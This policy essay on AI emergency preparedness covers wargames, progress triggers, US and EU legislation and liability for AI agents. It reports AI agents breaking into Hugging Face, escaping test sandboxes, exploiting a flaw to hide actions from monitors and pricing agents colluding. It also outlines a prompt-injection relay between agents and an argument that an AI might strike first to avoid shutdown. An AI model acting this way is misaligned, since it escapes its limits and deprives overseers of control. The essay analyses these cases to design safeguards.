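Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe one scenario in detail. Each run lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. They play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. It goes like this:

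1. An expert briefs the players. A huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it.
2. The players question the expert, argue about what the country should try to achieve, and recommend a response to the president.
3. A week passes in the story. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.
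4. The players recommend a new response and look back at their earlier one. In some runs they also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

A notetaker records the judgements the players' advice depended on, the abilities they wished the government had, and the playbooks (plans written in advance) they wanted. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different runs.

### What the players lacked

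In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to get forces ready around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily do both, so the players badly wanted a quick way to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, like better defending power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off.

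RAND has also reported on 26 games that it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The games were about a period in which people might lose technical control of AI while the economy and public trust collapsed. Each used one of five scenarios. Two were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula, and a third was about business and civil society. The other two were called Remote Control and Cyber Surprise.

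*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six runs of the Cyber Surprise wargame in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that repairs software so quickly that American spies are losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telecoms companies, and the evidence suggests but doesn't prove that China is responsible. The players had no reliable information about what the Chinese system could do. They also didn't know how advanced similar American models were, which a government could find out without spying. They had no playbook for protecting infrastructure or working with allies. Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use America's remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared.

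RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a smaller series of games about how a foreign government might exploit public anger about AI. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that stirs up Americans' grievances about job losses and AI safety, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

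The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. They also found gaps in authority. State and local officials might face the trouble first, but they had no clear channel to federal agencies, and nobody had settled who would lead when a campaign crossed state borders. The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses looked too weak, and RAND recommends writing playbooks for them in advance.

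Disagreement about the meaning of AGI also hindered players in a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what each meant by AGI. Those who expected the first AGI to bring a big advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. A committee that had already agreed on capability tests could at least have avoided arguing about the definition.

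A planner who expects several AGIs should run each scenario in more than one version. The agents in Robot Insurgency, for example, could come from three rival companies or be copies of an open model on thousands of private servers. If the plan works only when there is one company to call, the players should discover that within the first hour.

### What an exercise can't show

Players in the Societal Warfare games concluded that the Chinese campaign worked because people already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because its messages were convincing. That may be true, but RAND wrote the scenario, including the unrest, so the players' explanation of how an invented public behaved is not evidence of what real Americans would do.

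RAND also chooses who plays. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts at RAND or other organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. RAND invited many of them because they had worked on AI or national security, so they were probably more inclined than most people to take the scenario seriously. None of them represented people like the 22-year-old who can't find office work.

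The notes also record opinions. If every group asks for a faster way to trace cyberattacks, that shows the groups felt they needed it, but not that faster tracing would have saved anyone or that it is more useful than a backup generator.

An exercise is much better at exposing a gap than at proving that a remedy works. A single game with the right officials present can reveal that none of them knows who may order a data centre to disconnect. That is a good reason for the government to take part, as Canada's did in the spring of 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, ran with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI calls the findings preliminary.

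Governments can also measure more than RAND does. They can use their actual plan in an exercise, call the emergency number at 3 a.m. and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to decide. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, a problem that a practice email would have exposed with little effort.

Somebody then has to fix the problems an exercise reveals. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Cygnus, a three-day British exercise that showed the country wasn't ready for a severe flu pandemic. When Covid arrived, the government still hadn't acted on most of the lessons. If two exercises in a row reveal the same gap, people are running exercises instead of preparing.

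### Writing a trigger

In an exercise, a facilitator tells the players when the crisis has started. Real officials have no facilitator, so they need a trigger for action. A vague trigger such as "We will act if AI becomes dangerous" is of little use, because officials would still have to argue about what counts as dangerous and what to do. A usable trigger has five parts, and the table gives an invented example of each.

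| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How fast a developer's best models, including unreleased ones, are improving compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Threshold | A central estimate of at least 2 times the old pace, and a low estimate of at least 1.5 times, in two quarterly reviews in a row |
| Who measures | An outside evaluator that the government chooses and pays, with access to the developer's internal data |
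| Action | Within seven days, inspectors start work inside the company, and the government alerts other countries that have frontier developers |
| End | After 90 days, unless a minister renews the action and publishes the reasons |

Officials tend to forget to give emergency measures an end date. Without one, ministers may hesitate to start a measure, and companies will fight it much harder.

Real figures show how much the exact wording matters. METR, the evaluation group, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier pace, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the figure was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Neither result would meet the example's threshold,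 but both come close. If the threshold had been "about double", officials would have had to argue over whether 1.9 counted.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and METR's report. But Anthropic wrote the policy, so a government that relied on the threshold would also be relying on the company's interpretation of it.

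A plan can set several thresholds, with a stronger action at each. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control over AI. IST's *Q&A* explains that these levels should help officials see when to pause, take stock and step in before the risk grows. The action can also be fairly mild. Fist and colleagues want the government to give companies that cross a threshold an incentive to move resources from their riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

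A trigger isn't working if officials raise the threshold whenever a model gets near it.

### Three possible indicators

Three measures of AI progress look like natural choices for a trigger. None is good enough to use alone.

| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | Who produces it | How it can saturate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About a working week in November | METR | Models outgrow the longest tasks in the set |
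| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic | It can't go above 100% |
| Pace of improvement at Anthropic | About 1.9 times the earlier pace in October | METR, from Anthropic's data | The ratio has no ceiling, but the tests behind it do |

To measure a time horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. People often overlook that a model with a 40-hour horizon may take only a few minutes on a task that takes a person a working week, and that it will fail at about half of such tasks.

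In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because of the tasks it was using. For the next six months, nobody could have said confidently whether a model had reached a 40-hour threshold. METR added much longer tasks in November, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

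A government can use the doubling time to work out how early it needs to start preparing. Suppose it wants a new safety inspectorate running by the time models reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months. If the inspectorate takes two years to set up, the government would have had to start 6.7 doublings before the target, when the horizon was about an hour and 40 minutes, a level models passed in 2025. A threshold should be set at the level where work needs to start, which can be far below the level where the danger begins.

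The time horizon is also a better measure of some kinds of work than others. METR's new set includes tasks that need judgement, and models did badly on them. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a trigger tied to the time horizon could go off too early. A developer could also manipulate the score, raising it by training a model on similar tasks or lowering it by giving evaluators a weaker set-up.

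Anthropic's figure for research that Claude "leads" is closer to what worries people about recursive self-improvement. But the figure depends on a judgment about what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The word "leads" can also overstate Claude's autonomy. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR their research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous work by AI.

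Anthropic published the 26% figure voluntarily, when nothing depended on it. If a law required inspections at 30%, the company would have a reason to split projects into smaller pieces or redefine "leading" to keep the figure below 30%. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control, and this figure would be unusually easy to manipulate.

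A sustained doubling in the pace of progress is harder to fake by changing a definition, because it depends on what the models can do. But the measurement is still sensitive to the choice of models and the starting period. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A trigger limited to public models would therefore have gone off later. METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because if officials compared each year with the one before, the ratio would fall back to 1 after a lasting doubling in speed, and the alarm would stop.

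The choice of evidence matters even more. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very well, because Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the details might have helped other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable and would apply to any evaluator. A government could address it by letting its own staff see the full evidence in confidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* similarly recommends that governments become able to evaluate frontier systems themselves instead of relying on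 developers' reports.

### Who decided to stop, and who decided to resume

OpenAI has already paused some training in response to warning signs. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It told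 the public on 23 October.

OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up training time when no law required it to, and for testing its defences by attacking them. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. It had said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders can't measure that confidence. After the tests, it reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open how hard the remaining routes are to exploit.

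The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

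A company should be able to stop at once on its own authority, because it will usually see the problem first. It should need someone else's agreement to resume, because resuming is less urgent and the company, which loses money every day it waits, may be tempted to do it too soon. Aviation works this way. After the two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing couldn't put the aircraft back into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration lifted its grounding order, 20 months after issuing it.

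### How much to believe a warning sign

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an AI developer is about to lose control of its research systems. They then see a sign they have been watching for, which appears in 80% of cases where a developer is about to lose control and in 20% of cases where it isn't.

Many people would guess that the danger is now about 80% likely. To get the right answer, imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 100 of them the danger is real, and the sign appears in 80 of those. In the other 900 there is no danger, but the sign appears in 180 of them anyway. It has therefore appeared 260 times, and the danger was real in 80:

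80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

When the sign appears, the danger is three times as likely as before, but more than two-thirds of the alarms are false. Even if the sign appeared in every real case, the probability of danger after an alarm would rise only to 36%. Halving the false alarm rate, to 10% of harmless cases, would raise it to 47%.

A second sign with the same accuracy would bring the chance to 64%, but only if the two signs go wrong for different reasons. METR's time horizon and Anthropic's index both depend heavily on tasks that are easy to check, so they could easily mislead officials at the same time. The 80% and 20% figures are invented, so officials should try a range of figures before relying on any of them.

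At 31%, acting makes sense if its benefit when the danger is real is more than 2.25 times its harm when the alarm is false (180 ÷ 80). Sending in inspectors or stopping one training run for two weeks could easily pass that test, because the harm from a mistake is small and ends when the action does. Sabotaging a Chinese data centre, as some players in Cyber Surprise might have done, probably wouldn't, because it would be a mistake in more than two cases out of three and the government couldn't undo it.

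On 9 November 1979, computers at America's air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. The computers had been showing a training scenario. The false alarm did no lasting harm, mainly because the fighters could land again.

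Waiting can have irreversible consequences too. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights when the warning sign appears, the government can delay publication for a month and then allow it, but nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. With a 31% chance of serious danger, the government should order the delay.

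## Writing rules for AI systems that act among people

A government can delay a model's release only if the law allows it, and Congress hasn't passed a law on the subject. Besides emergency powers, rules for AI agents need to cover how someone harmed by an agent can find out who runs it and who will pay, and what agents may do without asking permission. The table shows the main American and European measures as of early December 2026.

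| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's rule against blaming the AI | Liability | State law |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Safety of frontier models | State laws (New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027) |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Safety, incident reports, withdrawal of models | Law, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
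| AI AGENT Act | Agents that shop and manage accounts for people | Proposed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by agents | Proposed |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for AI | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Proposed, and being rewritten |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency shutdowns | Proposed |

The federal bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

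### Tying each agent to a person or firm

When an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had rejected its code, he couldn't find out who was running it. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in a market to have an ID that leads to a legal owner. It could work like this:

1. The owner proves their identity to a registry and gets two linked keys, one secret and one public.
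2. The agent signs each message or order with the secret key.
3. Anyone who deals with the agent can check the signature against the public key in the registry.
4. If the agent does harm, the registry can name the owner. Any agents it has created belong to the same owner.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July 2026, would do some of this. Companies that provide agents to consumers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use large online platforms, and the FTC could remove companies that broke the rules from the register. Agents would also have to make clear to websites that a user had authorised them (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, 2026). In return, platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't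 deal with agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user. Websites may be unable to tell such agents from people.

Criminals won't register their agents, but registration can still be useful if banks and shops turn away unregistered ones, since that would make it harder for a criminal's agent to spend or move money. Registration could also help the police trace the owners of agents that cause accidents, as number plates do with most drivers. Privacy is a harder problem. A dissident might have good reasons to run an agent anonymously, and a registry that names every owner would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. The registry could keep names sealed until a court asked for them, but this would protect the dissident only in a country with honest courts.

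### Making someone liable

Companies sometimes try to blame the software. After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares, Air Canada told a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay in 2024. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American law leads to much the same result. Lawyers treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it, and in nearly every state a contract made by software can bind someone who never read it. In California, defendants can no longer argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

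Hacking is more difficult because the main federal law against it generally requires intent. If nobody at a company wanted its agent to break into a website, prosecutors may have no one to charge. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, tries to fix this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would cover two groups:

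- operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage;
- developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they could hack. The argument in court would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

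Liability rules may push the cost onto whoever has the least bargaining power. Dickinson Wright quotes one large AI provider's commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and one of the Act's titles deals with unconscionable limits on liability. Small developers might still struggle to pay for a serious accident, so a liability law works better if it also requires insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for a badly controlled agent or refuse to cover it. But they have few accident records, so early premiums will partly be guesses.

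### Limiting what agents may do alone

Some rules have to restrict agents before they act, because liability comes too late to help a patient whose hospital has lost its computers. The usual method is to give each agent only the permissions its job requires. An agent that analyses hospital bills can read the billing records but can't change a prescription or send money. Before riskier actions, the agent has to ask a person.

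European data protection law already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In the United States, Representative Josh Gottheimer's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for the secure use of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators in September that agents now act so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). For example, if a company runs 30,000 agents that each take one significant action an hour, and a person needs two minutes to check each action, the company would need 1,000 people checking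 at all times, and many of them would soon approve actions without reading them.

A rule doesn't have to require human review of every action. If only 1 action in 100 is large or hard to undo, people can check those, while software enforces simple limits on the rest, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted websites. However, a hundred small, reversible actions may add up to something large and irreversible, which is one reason to keep records.

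### Audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed rules on audits and incident reports. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places more requirements on larger developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out these tiers.

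| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously |

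The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The outside organisation has the harder job of judging whether the safeguards are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the calculation a company would make by itself, and it ignores who bears the risk.

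The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it. A patchwork AGI made of small agents could also fall outside the law.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had happened. If someone's life were in immediate danger, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for most reports. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

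OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by about 15 August instead of the email on 10 September. But the bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident and doesn't define it, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that one misbehaving agent didn't qualify. Even if it did, the report would have gone to the US Department of Commerce, not to Australia. A reporting law should also require the developer to tell the victim.

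Companies worry that incident reports will reveal trade secrets or show attackers their weaknesses. The bill therefore keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2028. This is probably too cautious. If one developer's agents find a way out of a common type of test environment, other developers need to know within days. The government could warn them about the flaw without saying who reported it.

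As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan now proposes to override only weaker state laws, so Illinois and others could keep stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she published a summary of the change on 19 November but no bill text. The new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. A single strict federal law would give companies one rule to follow instead of fifty, which they would prefer. A federal minimum is safer if Congress takes years to update its laws, because states can act in the meantime.

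### Emergency power to suspend a system

Two bills would let the American government suspend a model, and the European Commission can already have one restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Law |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
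| Grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a risk across the EU |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered | Largely outside the rules |
| Maximum fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

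Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk.

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to slow or stop their own systems, and the government could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order a company to restrict access or turn off one capability. The company might also have to move its customers to a backup or an older model, which would help a hospital that depended on the suspended one.

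In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use a kill switch law immediately against a cyberattack. He also fears that such a law would create a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what it requires.

He is right about speed. The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible, so no official could have ordered it to stop. The bill also would not have applied to that attack, because it covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. But an order could prevent a second attack while engineers find the cause of the first, and a company that must keep its off switch working can use it without waiting for the government. The objection about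 a false baseline is weaker, because officials can raise a minimum standard and few companies would do less about safety just because one existed.

Officials could also abuse the power, for example by suspending the model of a company that had criticised the president. The FRONTIER Act has fairly good protections against this. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Repeated renewals on the same evidence would be a sign that officials were misusing the power.

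The two bills conflict as introduced, so Congress would have to amend at least one before passing both. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security. In an emergency, the two departments could end up arguing about which of them is allowed to act.

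### When agents collude

Competition law mostly punishes agreements. If two petrol station owners agree on a price, they break the law, but if each watches the other's sign and keeps their own price high, they usually don't. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in simulated markets without sending each other messages. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually climbed back.

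Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrict competition, but a prosecutor still has to prove the agreement. A rule for AI agents could instead forbid the anticompetitive behaviour itself. Pierucci and colleagues propose a public "governance graph" that sets out what each agent may do, what the overseers can observe and the penalty for each violation. Software outside the agents would apply the penalties. In their companion experiment, a simulated market, this reduced severe collusion from half of the runs to about 6%. The simulated overseer could see everything, so a real regulator would do worse.

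Such a rule could punish honest firms. Prices also move together when everyone's costs rise, and copies of one model may choose the same price for the same reason that two calculators give the same answer. A regulator could check by putting the agents in a simulated market and making one of them cut its price. If the others start a price war and then return to the old price, that is much better evidence of collusion than similar prices alone.

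### Four layers of protection

Tests of single agents can miss collusion like this, so Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, only one of which concerns individual agents.

1. **Market design.** The people who run a marketplace for agents set its rules. They require IDs and tamper-proof records, and they might charge a small fee per message to discourage spam. An agent that wants a high-stakes job puts down a deposit, which it loses if an independent overseer finds it acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal, much as American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall.
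2. **Safety of each agent.** Before an agent may enter, it has to show that it resists manipulation, works as intended and stops when told to. Testers repeat these checks as their methods improve.
3. **Monitoring.** Software watches the whole market as it runs, and trained people have the authority to intervene. Other teams attack the market to find weaknesses, or reconstruct what happened after an accident.
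4. **Regulation.** Governments decide who is liable, what insurance agents need and how much power one group of agents may accumulate. They also try to stop agents from moving to the country with the weakest rules.

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If all four rely on the same AI model, they could all miss the same harmful event, just as banks that share a model could all reject the same applicant.

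Competition is another reason rules for single agents may not be enough. Safety checks take computing time, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive than a careless one and lose customers to it. Agents can also mislead one another. For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page. The first agent to read the page passes them on to a second, which trusts them because they came from another agent, even though it may have passed every test of how it handles web pages.

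Insulation is the part of this plan most likely to fail. Tomašev and colleagues want agent markets to operate separately from the open internet, the banks and critical infrastructure, with a gate at every connection. They acknowledge a "leakage problem": an agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every connection that makes it useful can also let harm out. A shopping agent, for example, is useless if it can't reach a shop. The AI AGENT Act would work against insulation by requiring large platforms to let agents in. Even a company that wants insulation may not achieve it, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from their test environments.

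It is probably too late to put ordinary shopping agents in a closed market. Isolation is much more realistic for experiments with large groups of agents, or for the software that runs a power station. For everything else, the checks should go where an agent's action takes effect. A bank can refuse a payment and a laboratory can refuse to make a piece of DNA, wherever the request came from.

### Three agents and $1,200

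Suppose a shopper asks her agent to buy two concert tickets for $300. The seller's agent is busy and doesn't reply within 30 seconds, so her agent resends the order with a new order number. It does this four times. The seller's agent treats each order number as a separate purchase. A payment agent from a third firm blocks duplicate payments, but only when the order numbers match, so it pays for all five orders. The shopper spends $1,500 on ten non-refundable tickets and loses $1,200.

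None of the agents malfunctioned, and each would have passed its own firm's tests. Changing any one of them would have prevented the loss.

The shopper could first ask the seller for a refund. Her agent's orders probably bind her, but courts sometimes cancel a contract when the other side had reason to know it was a mistake. Five identical orders in a few minutes look like a mistake. Rules on unauthorised bank payments might not help her, because she authorised the agent to pay. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act leaves open how shoppers, sellers, platforms and agent providers should divide such losses.

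If the seller refuses, the result depends on the liability rule.

**Fault-based liability** makes a firm pay if it failed to take reasonable care. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If this kind of mix-up happens once in 100,000 orders, the expected loss is 1.2 cents an order ($1,200 ÷ 100,000). If the shopper's agent could have reused the original order number for 0.2 cents an order, the firm that made the agent was careless and should pay. But if every possible fix cost 2 cents an order, no firm was careless, and the shopper would bear the whole loss.

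**Strict liability** makes a named party pay even if it was careful. Existing product liability law is strict in some respects, but it wouldn't help her much. American courts usually don't let people use it to recover purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, include software but cover only injury, damaged property and lost data. A legislature would have to write a new rule and choose who pays.

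**Shared liability** divides the loss among the firms. A court might assign 50% ($600) to the firm behind the shopper's agent, 30% ($360) to the firm behind the seller's agent and 20% ($240) to the payment firm. If the payment firm has gone bankrupt, the shopper loses that $240 unless joint and several liability applies, which lets her collect it from the other two.

| Rule | What the shopper has to show | Who pays | Records needed |
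|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | A firm skipped a reasonable precaution, which caused the loss | The careless firm, or the shopper if there was none | Design documents, test results and earlier complaints |
| Strict, on the firm behind her agent | Her agent bought tickets she hadn't asked for | That firm | Her instruction, the orders and the receipts |
| Shared | The three agents caused the loss together | All three firms | Logs from all three, with matching times and order numbers |

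The AI AGENT Act would make her agent's provider keep auditable records, but it is less clear that the seller would have to. Without the seller's log, the court would struggle to divide the loss. Nobody would sue anyway, because the lawyers would cost $50,000 and the dispute is over $1,200.

For losses like this one, the best rule is probably to hold the firm behind the shopper's agent strictly liable and let it reclaim part of the money from the others under a split agreed in advance. The shopper chose that firm and has a contract with it, and the firm can spread the cost over its customers at about a cent an order. It would also have a reason to refuse to deal with sellers' agents that are badly designed. The firm should keep the shopper's original instruction to protect itself against shoppers who change their minds and blame the agent.

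This solution doesn't work well for disasters. If three agents together shut down a hospital, the patients will not have chosen any of the firms, and the damage could bankrupt one of them. In such cases, joint and several liability with compulsory insurance is better, and a proper investigation is worth the cost.

### Whether an AI system should have legal status

Nobody in the ticket case can sue the agents themselves, because in law they are tools. A legislature could change that by making them legal persons. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and doesn't have to be human. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave this status to the Whanganui River. Courts also let creditors bring a case against a ship when its owner is far away.

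The case against giving AI systems legal status is mostly about responsibility. An owner could put $1,000 in an agent's name and let it run up $1 million in losses, then tell the victims to sue the agent. Courts can't jail an agent, and a fine may not deter it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape responsibility.

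Supporters of a limited status reply that companies pose the same danger, and that the law manages it with insurance, minimum capital and the power to pursue owners who hide behind an empty company. Tomašev and colleagues see company law as a model for groups of agents. A court can hold a firm liable without working out which employee made the mistake, and it might treat a group of agents similarly, which would be useful if the group caused harm and nobody could tell which agents were responsible. But a compulsory insurance fund could pay the victims just as well without making the group a legal person.

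Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein made a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They worry that a capable AI with its own goals would have good reason to strike first if people could switch it off or take everything it had at any moment. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it might gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. That depends on the AI having lasting goals that property would serve, and on courts remaining strong enough to enforce the bargain. Property rights could also speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because an AI that works day and night and never dies could accumulate wealth much faster than people can. The argument is premature for the agents of 2026, though it may become much more important.

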